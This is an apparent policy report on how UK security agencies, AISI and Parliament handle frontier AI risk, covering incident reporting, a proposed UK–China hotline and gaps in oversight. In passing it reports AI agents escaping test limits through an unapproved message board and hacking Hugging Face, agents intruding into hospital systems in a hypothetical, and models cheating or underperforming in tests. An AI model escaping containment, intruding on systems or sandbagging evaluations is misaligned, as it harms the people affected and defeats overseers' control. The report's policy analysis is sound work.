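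The threshold for reporting also needs care. A 2025 California law gave frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, but defined such incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. An intrusion into a statistics portal might not have counted. Aviation has a better approach. Airlines and pilots also report certain events that hurt nobody, and regulators generally do not punish honest mistakes. According to Woollacott, Narayan's October plans included work on identifying both near misses and serious AI incidents. The Medicare breach would be a good test of any draft, because a threshold that excluded a British version of it would be too high.

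Exercises cost less than new laws and can start sooner. A useful one would run on a Friday night and require the players to call the developer and the hosting company on their real numbers. Halfway through, the organisers could announce that the model is open-weight and see which parts of the plan still work. But the government does not always act on what it learns from exercises. Exercise Cygnus in 2016 showed that the country was not ready for a severe flu pandemic, and officials had carried out only some of its recommendations when Covid-19 arrived. An exercise on AI therefore needs a named official who must report to Parliament a year later on what has changed.

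The government's plans are less specific than these proposals. In October Narayan promised to create a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, use frontier AI more in the government's cyber defences, and re-examine the cyber bill. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, also highlighted new incident response and changes to legislation. The September statement had already committed £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan to two programmes, one on AI incident response and the other on AI biosecurity, without dividing the sum between them.

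A specialist team would have been most useful at 2am on the Saturday, because it would have asked for the agent's records before looking for a human attacker. It could not have helped the nurse or the engineer, who did not know that they had an AI incident. In his speech Narayan promised to "use every power at our disposal" and to "legislate wherever necessary". The promise to legislate matters more, because the powers available to him on the Saturday morning would have been either very blunt or limited to the UK.

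The most effective measure may be routine security. In August the NCSC published advice on deploying AI agents securely, and a contractor that limited the agent's permissions and monitored its actions could have stopped the incident at hour 0. The advice is voluntary, but Narayan told Parliament that ministers would consider stronger protections through a forthcoming statutory code or the Cyber Assessment Framework, the NCSC's checklist for essential services. The checklist could require every hospital trust to know which agents can change its records and to practise disconnecting them.

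### Whether the planning takes effort from human threats

Sceptics can point to how much else MI5 has to do. McCallum said that its work on terrorism and on hostile states was now roughly equal in scale, according to CNN. In the month before his speech, police had arrested several men over a suspected plot against RAF Fairford, an airbase used by American forces. The Prime Minister blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iranian officials denied it. Adler thinks MI5 is already badly prepared for foreign terrorism. By contrast, no AI agent acting on its own is known to have killed anyone in Britain, and the summer's incidents came from tests that better security would have contained.

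Talk of runaway AI may also draw attention away from more ordinary problems. Less than two weeks before his October speech, Narayan himself complained that there was too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Expert opinion gave him some support. In January, the House of Lords Library reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control but disagreed about whether they ever would.

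That January view looks less convincing now, because within months agents were getting out of test environments and into other people's systems. The length of the cyber tasks that models can complete is also doubling every five months, according to the September statement, so waiting for firmer evidence would leave little time to prepare.

Most of the preparation would also help against human attackers, so it would not be a diversion. The hospitals in the hypothetical case need to be able to disconnect their systems and restore their records whether the intruder is an AI agent, a criminal or a Russian officer, and for the first 12 hours nobody knows which. The NCSC also needs a quick way to reach AI developers when a human attacker is using their models.

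The sceptics have a stronger case about MI5's investigators, who are skilled at understanding people. Moving them from terrorist cases to study agents with no human behind them would waste that skill. Work that is useful only against a runaway agent, such as rehearsing what to do when it ignores its own developer, needs a few technical specialists, whom AISI and the NCSC already employ.

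## Dealing with allies, China and foreign AI companies

In the hypothetical hospital case, the developer was in California and the rented servers were in the Netherlands, so British officials could only ask for help. Much the same would be true in most serious AI incidents, because the companies with the strongest models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is in California. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sees new models early only because their developers agree to it.

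The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that Alibaba counted more than 3 billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months, more than Meta's or Google's open models had. Many are probably automated repeat downloads by the same companies, so the number of users is likely to be much smaller.

AISI can test a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's permission, but only once criminals can download it too, so any warning comes too late to change what they have.

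### Allies who share secrets and tests

The Five Eyes alliance grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States to share intercepted communications. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. American agencies collect far more than GCHQ could alone, so they probably supply much of what Britain knows about Chinese military AI.

An agency that receives a secret from an ally normally cannot pass it on without the ally's consent. An assessment by MI5's new AI centre may therefore depend on an American report that AISI's scientists are not allowed to read. The rule also limits what Britain could tell China in a crisis.

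The five countries also publish advice together. In April 2024 their cyber agencies issued *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations that run AI models built by somebody else. A bank with offices in London, Sydney and Toronto gets one set of instructions instead of three, and is more likely to follow them. Joint advice tends to be general because it has to satisfy every agency that signs it, though the alliance's June 2026 alert, with its warning about months rather than years, was unusually blunt.

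MI6 and the CIA can work closely on Chinese espionage while their governments differ over how much to fear American AI models. On the day the head of MI6 warned in Qatar of AI's dangers, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, responded from a defence conference in California. According to Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?*, Ratcliffe stressed the technology's potential in medical research and in food and water security, and said people should make sure it is "properly directed for the right things".

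AISI has its own foreign partners. In April 2024 it signed an agreement with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Two teams are more likely than one to notice a badly designed test, and the developer has to answer most questions only once. But the partnership could not prevent the interruption of September 2026, because the White House made that decision and an agreement between two technical institutes does not bind the president.

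An international network of AI institutes began work in November 2024. Its founding members included the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Kenya and the European Union. Members have tested models together in several languages. This is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Swahili, which a tester in London could easily miss. China, which has the leading open-weight developers, is not a member, so the network provides no direct channel to it.

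### Metreweli's speech in Doha

Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, spoke at the Doha Forum, an annual diplomatic conference in Qatar, on 5 December 2026. Her speech began with war and the loss of trust between countries (Metreweli, 2026, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, transcript on GOV.UK). She argued that hostile acts short of war have no established rules, which makes it easier for governments to misread each other. If governments also have increasingly autonomous tools, she said, "we may face unprecedented danger."

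MI6 is tracking what Metreweli called "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks", according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). Rogue actors might use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack critical infrastructure or the cryptography the global economy depends on. These risks all involve misuse, which fits MI6's remit.

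Metreweli's warning about cryptography adds to what MI5 said in October. Cryptography protects bank payments and lets a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. If an AI model found a weakness in a widely used cryptographic method, an attacker might be able to forge updates, and defenders would lose their usual way of repairing the damage. Replacing such a method across an economy takes years. Gulf News reported that the AI industry and the US National Security Agency gave a similar warning the same week as Metreweli.

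Metreweli also described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as "imminent". She wanted mechanisms to ensure that AI's capabilities "don't surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them". Faster development would leave less time for testing. For example, if the first model took 12 months to develop and each later one took half as long as the one before, five generations would take about 23 months instead of five years, and testers would have less than a month for the last. Shortages of chips or slow experiments could well prevent development from speeding up this much.

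"Imminent" is not a term on the government's probability yardstick, and Metreweli gave no date. MI6 works with the AI companies, and much of the evidence about self-improvement is in the companies' internal records. Anthropic declined to show some of these records to a parliamentary committee in November. AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister with a related warning six days before the speech. The two warnings may be based on the same company data, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

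### Three requests to developers

Metreweli asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release. She also asked them to give priority to defenders when a model has serious offensive capabilities, and to keep a human at the point of decision as AI systems gain autonomy.

"Released models cannot be recalled," Metreweli said. This is literally true of open-weight models, but the developer of a closed model can withdraw or restrict it, though not undo the harm already done. Some American companies have begun to move in the direction she wants. In October Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, about as much access as its own risk assessors have, according to Lin. OpenAI said in September that outside groups could test its models during training, but Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let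 outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access. Testing during training is better than testing just before a launch, because a company will be reluctant to delay a launch it has already planned.

If every leading developer accepted the request for pre-release testing, AISI could not test all the models properly with its present staff. *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reports Metreweli's statement that AISI receives 0.004% of global AI spending. Given AISI's budget of £66 million, this implies global spending of about £1.65 trillion. Most of that presumably pays for chips, buildings and commercial software, so the comparison makes AISI look smaller than it is.

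Giving defenders priority could mean letting the makers of operating systems use a powerful model for a few weeks before anyone else, so that they could find and repair flaws. An open-weight developer could do the same by publishing the model's weights later.

However, each country may have its own defenders in mind. Since 2021 Chinese companies have had to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days, and Western officials suspect that Chinese intelligence sees the reports. Beijing could reply that GCHQ also keeps some flaws secret. A programme that gave early access only to software makers would attract less suspicion than one that included governments.

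Developers can easily agree to the request for human control, but it is difficult to check whether they have met it. A person who has to approve 300 actions an hour has 12 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. Developers would have to limit how many decisions reach one person, or reserve human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

### The proposal to China

Metreweli acknowledged that China poses a security challenge to Britain, but said that "we can agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting, testing and evaluation", and on the principle that humans must stay in control. She said Chinese laboratories are at the cutting edge of open-weight development and the Chinese government has "a valuable voice".

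The UK and China have not announced an agreement. Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) notes that Metreweli, the MI6 chief, gave no timetable and that the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which both countries backed, did not set up a hotline.

The US was the first to plan an AI incident line. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes how US officials announced the plans before President Trump met President Xi in Washington in September. The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

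China may find some of Metreweli's proposals easier to accept than others. Three days before the speech, Gao Wen, who sits on a committee that advises the Chinese state on AI, rejected calls from American AI companies to slow down, telling a forum in Hong Kong, "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers prefer targeted safeguards.

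A hotline fits that position because it delays nobody's research, but compulsory testing by foreigners before release conflicts with it. At the Doha Forum, Wang Huiyao, the head of a Chinese think tank, called for more dialogue on AI governance, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. Almost any government could endorse such a general remark, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing would sign.

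### How a hotline would work

The best-known model for a crisis hotline is the line between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, one of the Soviet leader's messages had taken about 12 hours to reach American officials in readable form. The line used teleprinters because written messages are harder to misunderstand and give the reader time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other side translated. Operators sent test messages every hour to catch failures quickly.

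The line proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to investigate and had not joined the war. A similar message could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other.

Suppose an AI agent built on a Chinese open-weight model is breaking into British water companies from rented servers in Shenzhen. Chinese intelligence or criminals may be directing it, or it may be acting on its own. British officials can't tell which, and only Chinese officials can switch off the servers quickly.

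Officials, rather than heads of government, should make the first call. A duty officer at the NCSC could contact CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, within minutes and without waking a minister. Leaders would need a separate line in case officials failed to resolve the problem or either side began to consider retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar arrangement in 1987, with centres whose staff stayed in practice by exchanging routine notices about missiles.

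The first message could be short, giving the servers' addresses, the times of the intrusions and the name of the model, and asking China to disconnect the machines and keep their records. The NCSC would not have to name the water companies or explain how it had found the servers. The two sides would also need to agree in advance on what to report. A 1971 agreement between the US and the Soviet Union covered any "unexplained" incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Similar wording would suit AI because either side could call without first accepting blame.

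The receiver then has to know the message is genuine. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union each delivered the coding tapes for their own messages through their embassy in the other's capital. Britain and China could exchange digital keys in the same way. Authentication matters more now that software can imitate a minister's voice, and written messages secured with keys would be much safer than a video call. Inquisitr's *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI* (2026) reports that Metreweli blamed Russia for a fake transcript of a call between Andy Burnham and the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

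A genuine message can still contain a lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that British officials think there is a 60% chance that the Shenzhen agent belongs to the Chinese state. They expect China to disconnect the servers 90% of the time if the agent is not its own, and 50% of the time if it is. If China disconnects them, the chance that the state was responsible falls only to about 45%. If China refuses, it rises to about 88%. The officials would therefore learn much more from a refusal than from cooperation. But the main reason to call is that cooperation would stop the attack, whoever had started it.

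Britain and China would both have reasons to keep quiet. By sharing details, Britain might reveal which intrusions GCHQ can detect or which water companies have poor defences. It might also need permission from the United States to mention evidence the Americans had supplied. Chinese officials might fear public blame or new sanctions if they admitted that one of their systems had failed. An engineer in Shenzhen might worry that sending technical records to London would break China's broad espionage law. Either government might also suspect the other of using a call to gain time during a real attack.

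A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although their ministries had had a direct telephone link since 2008. When relations are bad, a government can easily ignore a line used only in emergencies. Weekly exchanges about minor AI incidents would make a refusal to answer more noticeable and probably more embarrassing.

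A hotline between London and Beijing would also be no help in many important incidents. If an American company's AI agent got into Chinese hospitals' computer systems, for example, Beijing would need to talk to Washington. Britain could design its hotline to match the American one, so that Chinese officials have only one procedure to learn.

Britain and China can leave technical details out of incident reports, but tests of dangerous abilities are hard to share because a good set of questions about pathogens could help someone make a pathogen. The two countries could start by sharing methods for detecting when a model cheats or deliberately underperforms in tests. Both governments need these methods, and sharing them would reveal few military secrets.

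### An intelligence chief as a diplomat

MI6 has useful experience of talking to people whom ministers cannot meet in public. In private, an adversary may admit a problem that it would deny to a foreign minister. Metreweli said she had "felt the value of the quiet channels" to adversaries, who often share her concerns. In 2003 MI6 and the CIA held months of secret talks with Libya, after which Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

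An intelligence agency can also tell its government's negotiators what the other side fears. In the early 1980s Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for MI6, reported that Soviet leaders sincerely feared a surprise nuclear attack. Western governments had tended to dismiss such talk as propaganda. Similar intelligence would help Britain judge whether Chinese leaders worry about losing control of AI or merely want to slow American companies down.

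The same history gives rivals a reason to distrust the offer. In a speech on 15 December 2025, MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli described most of the service's work as "undercover, recruiting and running agents" (Metreweli, 2025). Chinese security officials will naturally ask whether a British expert who comes to discuss incident reporting is there to recruit their engineers, just as British officials would about a visitor from China's Ministry of State Security.

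In May 2026 GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, spoke of a "narrowing window for the U.K. and allies to stay ahead" as Russia and China increased their espionage (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The U.K.’s top spy says the window to stay ahead of China*). An official in Beijing who reads both speeches could conclude that Britain wants information about Chinese models in order to stay ahead of them, although a government can compete with a rival and still want a hotline, as Washington did with Moscow.

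Scientists could lose the most. AISI's researchers can discuss testing with Chinese academics partly because AISI is outside the intelligence agencies. If those conversations start to look like part of an MI6 plan, Chinese participants may stay away to protect themselves. The Libyan talks are also a warning, because MI6's new relationship with Libya's intelligence service contributed to the kidnapping of Gaddafi's opponents and their transfer to Libyan prisons. In 2018 the British government apologised to one of those opponents and his wife.

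Metreweli's speech was probably worth making, because a public offer from the head of MI6 shows that the British security establishment would accept such a deal. MI6 should then step back. The Foreign Office could negotiate the agreement, and the NCSC could run the line, since it has a public role in handling incidents. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so China may ask for a different contact. AISI would be a reasonable alternative for incidents that do not involve an attack.

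### The G20 presidency

The UK will chair the G20 in 2027. Burnham has promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda, according to Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026), and Metreweli said Britain would seek a global agreement on "AI for Good". Neither has said publicly what the agreement would require.

The G20 is a sensible place to try. It includes the United States, China and most other countries with serious AI developers, whereas the Five Eyes and the network of AI institutes exclude China. But it can't enforce anything, and its statements normally need every member's consent. Members may also bring up the UK's decision not to sign the 2025 Paris summit declaration, which China signed.

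In 2015 the G20's members agreed that no country should hack to steal business secrets for commercial advantage, and China gave Britain a similar promise directly. Three years later Britain accused a group working for Chinese intelligence of doing so. A broad promise to keep humans in control of AI would be even harder to check.

Britain would do better to ask for a small commitment that other governments can test, such as a shared list of duty officers for AI incidents. For 20 countries, the list would need only 20 entries, while separate hotlines between them would require 190 links. The United Nations has had a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents since 2024, and G20 members could each add a contact for AI incidents, staffed day and night. Other governments could check that the contact was staffed by calling the number at night.

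## Oversight of the agencies and the case against a security-led approach

Very few people outside the government can see most of the agencies' work on AI. The same would be true of any reports of AI incidents that British officials exchanged with Beijing. Ministers, one parliamentary committee, a team of judges and inspectors, and a tribunal can see secret material, but most MPs and most scientists who study AI cannot.

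### Who can see what

Ministers see more of the agencies' work than any other overseer. The Home Secretary and the Foreign Secretary approve most of the agencies' warrants, read their assessments and can question their heads. They also take the blame when an agency fails, which gives them a reason to keep its mistakes quiet.

The Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament, who routinely read highly classified papers. It oversees MI5, MI6, GCHQ, Defence Intelligence, the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the National Security Secretariat in the Cabinet Office, and the Home Office's Homeland Security Group (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2026). The committee examines their policies, spending and administration, but it has more limited access to operations, and ministers can withhold especially sensitive information. The Prime Minister checks its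 reports for secrets before Parliament receives them.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the use of intrusive powers such as hacking and phone interception. Judicial commissioners approve warrants, and inspectors later check how the agencies used them. According to a ministerial statement, this oversight covers more than 600 public authorities (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Commissioner's staff check whether an agency used its powers lawfully, not whether its analysts reached the right conclusion. Analysts normally need no warrant to judge whether a new model would help a terrorist, so the Commissioner may never see that judgement.

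The Investigatory Powers Tribunal is a court for people who believe an agency has spied on them unlawfully or breached their rights. Its judges can read secret evidence, but someone who loses usually learns only that the Tribunal did not decide in their favour. In January 2023 the Tribunal ruled that MI5 had broken the law for years by holding personal data without proper safeguards.

Select committees question ministers and officials, mostly in public. Several follow AI, including the business and science committees. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, with members from both Houses, examines how the government makes and carries out that strategy.

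| Overseer | What it can see | What it is likely to miss on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Nearly everything they ask for | Problems that officials do not bring to them |
| Intelligence and Security Committee | Classified policy and spending, and some operations | Work by bodies that are not on its list |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Warrants, and records of how agencies used them | Assessments that needed no warrant |
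| Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Secret evidence relevant to a complaint | Harm to people who do not know about it |
| Select committees | Public evidence, and whatever witnesses agree to share | Nearly everything classified |

All these overseers depend partly on the agencies' honesty. In 2025 MI5 apologised for giving the High Court false evidence about what one of its officers had told a BBC journalist. The court learned the truth because the journalist had kept records of the conversations. Someone who doubts an agency's account of an AI model will rarely have their own records to check it against.

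### What the overseers have said about AI

The bodies with the best access have said the least about AI in public. The threat summary in the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) has three sentences on AI, all about cyber attacks, and they add little to what the NCSC had already published. The committee's two open inquiries in March 2025 were on Iran and cloud computing. It may well have discussed frontier AI in private since then.

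IPCO (2025), the Commissioner's office, published two documents on AI in spring 2025 but stressed that it was interested specifically in how public authorities use the technology. IPCO's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) has a chapter on technology and a report from the panel of technical experts who advise the Commissioner. The Commissioner sent the annual report to the Prime Minister in July 2025, and Parliament received it on 16 December, between one and two years after the events it covers. The Tribunal does not appear to have published a judgment about AI.

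Select committees have been much more active. On 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unapproved message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Onwurah asked what reporting rules applied to such an incident.

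On 13 October, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave. It then put that evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed a month later. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models or stop a release, and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims.

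### Where AITAC and AISI fall between committees

The Intelligence and Security Committee oversees MI5, and therefore MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC). Its oversight should also cover the work that AISI experts do while on loan to AITAC, but not their work at AISI itself, because AISI is not on the list of bodies it oversees. AITAC also has staff from the National Crime Agency, which the Home Affairs Committee normally scrutinises.

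Parliamentary oversight of AISI became more confusing in July 2026, when AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally covers that department, but Byrne's committee has done most of the recent work on AISI, and Onwurah's covered AISI's previous department. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported in August that Onwurah was still asking ministers to confirm where the old department's teams would go.

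If AISI found in a test that a model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, but AITAC told ministers that the risk was low, Byrne's committee could ask AISI's director about the test but could not normally read AITAC's assessment. The Intelligence and Security Committee could ask for the assessment and invite AISI to give evidence, but it has no clear right to AISI's records. Both committees could do their jobs properly without anyone in Parliament comparing AISI's record of the test with AITAC's assessment.

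The Investment Security Unit, which examines foreign takeovers with the agencies' help, is a precedent for this. It spent some time in the National Security Secretariat, one of the bodies the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees, but scrutiny of the unit stayed with the business committee, which could not routinely handle classified papers. The July reorganisation, set out in *Machinery of Government changes*, moved the unit to the business department, which the business committee oversees. The committee still lacks the secure computers and vetted staff it needs to read the unit's secret papers.

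The Intelligence and Security Committee blames a memorandum it agreed with the Prime Minister in 2013, which lists the bodies it oversees. Successive governments had not updated the memorandum by the time of the committee's annual report. The committee argues that its remit covers all the government's intelligence and security activity, whether or not a body is listed. If that is right, it could examine AISI's classified work now, but a minister who disagreed could refuse to cooperate.

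The committee was also short of staff. When Parliament widened its remit in 2013, ministers agreed to a budget of £1.84 million and about 15 staff. By 2024/25 it had £1.425 million and nine posts, while the organisations it oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. Officials confirmed in May 2025 that it could recruit 15 more people.

The Cabinet Office employs the committee's staff, even though the committee oversees parts of the Cabinet Office. The committee has complained of interference and wants an independent office. In March 2026 its press officer still had a Cabinet Office email address. If the committee also oversaw AISI, its staff would be examining another part of the department that employs them.

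### Secrecy keeps evidence from the people who could check it

Critics of secrecy argue that many claims about AI risk are scientific claims, such as whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, which experiments can test. They say that scientists find mistakes by checking each other's methods and data. Because the agencies withhold both, these critics argue, policy may rest on errors that an outside expert would have noticed quickly.

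The first two premises are sound. The claim that the agencies withhold the evidence is only partly true, because AISI publishes many of its results and methods, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AI safety non-profits around the world use its testing tools. Companies also keep much of the relevant evidence secret. Anthropic, for example, refused to give MPs the full text of METR's report, and opening MI5's files would not reveal how Anthropic's models are speeding up its own research.

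The best reply on the agencies' behalf is that cleared overseers can check secret evidence for everyone else. Publishing the exact questions that got past a chatbot's safeguards would help future terrorists, but showing them to the nine parliamentarians on the oversight committee would not. This works well for questions of law or spending but less well for virology or computer science, because a politician may be unable to tell whether a classified test was any good. One member, Baroness Brown of Cambridge, is a distinguished engineer, but she cannot check every field. The committee has said it needs to bring in subject experts and could not do so with its old staffing.

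Secret oversight is also slow. The committee finished its report on Iran in November 2023, but the report did not come out until July 2025, partly because a general election interrupted the checks. If the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete doubles every five months, the rate the government cited in September, a report on AI delayed by the same 20 months would describe models that could only complete tasks one-sixteenth as long as current models can.

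The objection therefore holds only against blanket secrecy. Agencies could let a few outside scientists with security clearance examine the evidence behind their most important judgements, and publish those scientists' verdicts without the dangerous details.

### Agencies that use AI may be poor judges of its risks

GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said in May 2026 that AI can help spies "find needles in haystacks quicker than ever before", according to Arab News' *UK cyberspying chief calls AI ‘an unstoppable force’ and warns about Russia*. She also mentioned translation and better algorithms. Privacy International, a campaign group that often takes the agencies to court, suggests in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* that they can probably also use AI to map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets. The group relied partly on what other countries do and what the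 tools can do, so its list shows plausible uses rather than what MI5 or GCHQ actually has.

The objection to a security-led approach is that the agencies now advising ministers on the dangers of AI also gain from powerful AI, and organisations tend to be less critical of tools they depend on. Ministers may therefore hear too little about dangers from the agencies' own use of AI, such as a program wrongly linking an innocent person to a terrorist. Privacy International adds that the agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data-protection, human-rights and equality law, so the victim of such an error might find it hard to discover or challenge it.

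GCHQ already faces a conflict of this kind when it discovers a software flaw. It can tell the software's maker, which protects everyone who uses the program, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into a target's computer. It decides through a procedure called the equities process, which it described publicly in November 2018.

The process starts from a presumption in favour of disclosure. A panel of technical experts from the agencies, including the NCSC, examines the flaw. If they think there is a case for keeping it secret, a board decides, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC. Its members consider how the flaw could be fixed, how much intelligence it would provide, whether there is another way to get that intelligence, and how much harm Britain would suffer if someone else found the flaw. The head of the NCSC oversees the system, and GCHQ's director or the Foreign Secretary can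 settle the hardest cases. The board reviews each flaw it keeps secret at least once a year, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner oversees the process. The process normally excludes some flaws, such as those in products whose makers no longer issue updates.

AI makes keeping a flaw secret riskier, because other people are more likely to find it. If there is a 1% chance each month that somebody else discovers a particular flaw, the chance over a year is about 11%. If AI tools raise the monthly chance to 10%, the yearly chance is about 72%. An annual review made sense at the lower rate, but at the higher rate somebody else would probably find the flaw before the board reviewed it again. GCHQ should review the flaws it keeps secret every month or two, and immediately after the release of a model that is much better at finding them.

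It is also unclear whether the process covers weaknesses in AI models. If GCHQ found a phrase that made a popular Chinese model reveal its users' data, it might want to exploit it, but British companies using the model would want a warning. A similar conflict could arise if AISI told GCHQ how to defeat an American model's safeguards. AISI depends on developers' trust, so it should promise to report every such weakness to them, even if GCHQ would prefer it not to.

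The best reply to the objection is that people learn a technology's faults by using it, and that the heads of MI5 and MI6 have warned about AI more loudly than most ministers. If anything, an agency that wants a larger budget has a reason to exaggerate threats from other people. The bias is most likely to affect how the agencies judge their own surveillance, so they can reasonably assess hostile states and terrorists while someone else assesses the AI they use. The Commissioner is the obvious choice because his office already inspects the agencies' use of intrusive powers.

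### A security focus may crowd out discrimination and job loss

The objection to a security-led approach is that spies and soldiers naturally direct the government's limited money, attention and technical staff towards attacks and catastrophes, while no one takes charge of the more ordinary harms already happening to many people. For example, an MI5 threat assessment is unlikely to cover a woman whom a hiring program wrongly rejects.

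The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and that some people harmed by AI will be unable to get redress. It cites the use of AI to profile prisoners, which disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and to flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee credits the government with reducing some risks, "especially around national security", which is roughly the imbalance that critics of a security-led approach describe.

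When ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, they said that the science department dealt with bias "in other places", including a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The competition offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023, less than 1% of what AISI now spends in a year. The government has since abolished the science department. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* found that many of the regulators who might fill the gap lacked the resources, powers and technical expertise to deal properly with bias and privacy.

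Byrne's committee had a smaller version of the problem while studying AI and jobs. In a letter of 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, then offered a date when MPs would be away. AISI was busy that summer with the fallout from its own cyber tests, so the delay may have had little to do with its priorities. But the committee wanted AISI's evidence on employment and had nobody else to ask with equivalent technical knowledge.

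None of this proves that security work caused the neglect, and nothing suggests that AISI's budget would go to the equality regulator if AISI closed. Intelligence officers would also be poorly suited to investigating hiring software, and most people would be alarmed if MI5 started collecting data on employers' decisions. The best reply is therefore that security bodies should stick to security and ministers should fund the other work separately. That is persuasive only if ministers do fund it, and so far they have spent far more on security.

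### Advice may help ministers to postpone legislation

The last objection is that when an AI incident frightens the public, ministers can easily relieve some of the pressure to act by opening a centre or asking for another assessment. AI companies can still ignore the resulting advice, so the danger that caused the alarm remains, and the government can do the same after the next incident.

The record fits this account fairly well. Labour promised binding rules in 2024 but had not passed them by December 2026. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI's job was to build evidence to inform government decisions. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". MI5's new centre followed three weeks later. Byrne said in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee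 opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act".

The argument's weak point is its claim that advice causes the delay. Ministers had other reasons to wait, including their hopes of attracting investment and their dependence on the United States for access to models. They might have put off a bill even if AISI had never existed. Five days after Byrne's statement, the government tabled its AI amendment to the cyber bill, so the autumn's evidence may have sped up legislation. Inaction also became harder to defend after Downing Street published AISI's letter to the Prime Minister, in which de Zoete and Burnikell warned about AI development.

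Supporters of waiting can also argue that early laws would have aimed at the wrong thing. A bill written in 2024 would probably have concentrated on chatbots and might have barely covered agents that break into other people's computers. This is their best reply, but it applies much less to basic powers. Parliament could have required companies to hand over models for testing and report serious accidents without knowing what the models of 2026 would do. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee testing, accident reports, or any action when a company's safety assessment differs from the government's.

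A deadline for the government to respond could stop advice from becoming a substitute for decisions. For example, if AISI advised against a release and the company went ahead, the minister might have 14 days to tell Parliament what the government would do. The minister could still decide to do nothing, but would have to defend that choice in public.

### Three remedies compared

| Problem | Published assessments | Statutory, independent AISI | Wider access for committees |
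|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot check the evidence | Large improvement | Some, if the law protects publication | Some, through cleared MPs and staff |
| Agencies judge their own tools | Little | Some, if AISI can examine those tools | Large improvement |
| Discrimination and job loss get little attention | None | Some, if Parliament adds them to its duties | Little |
| Advice replaces decisions | Some, because inaction is more visible | Large, if developers must submit models | Some, through public pressure |
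| AITAC and AISI fall between committees | None | Some, if the law names a committee | Solves most of it |

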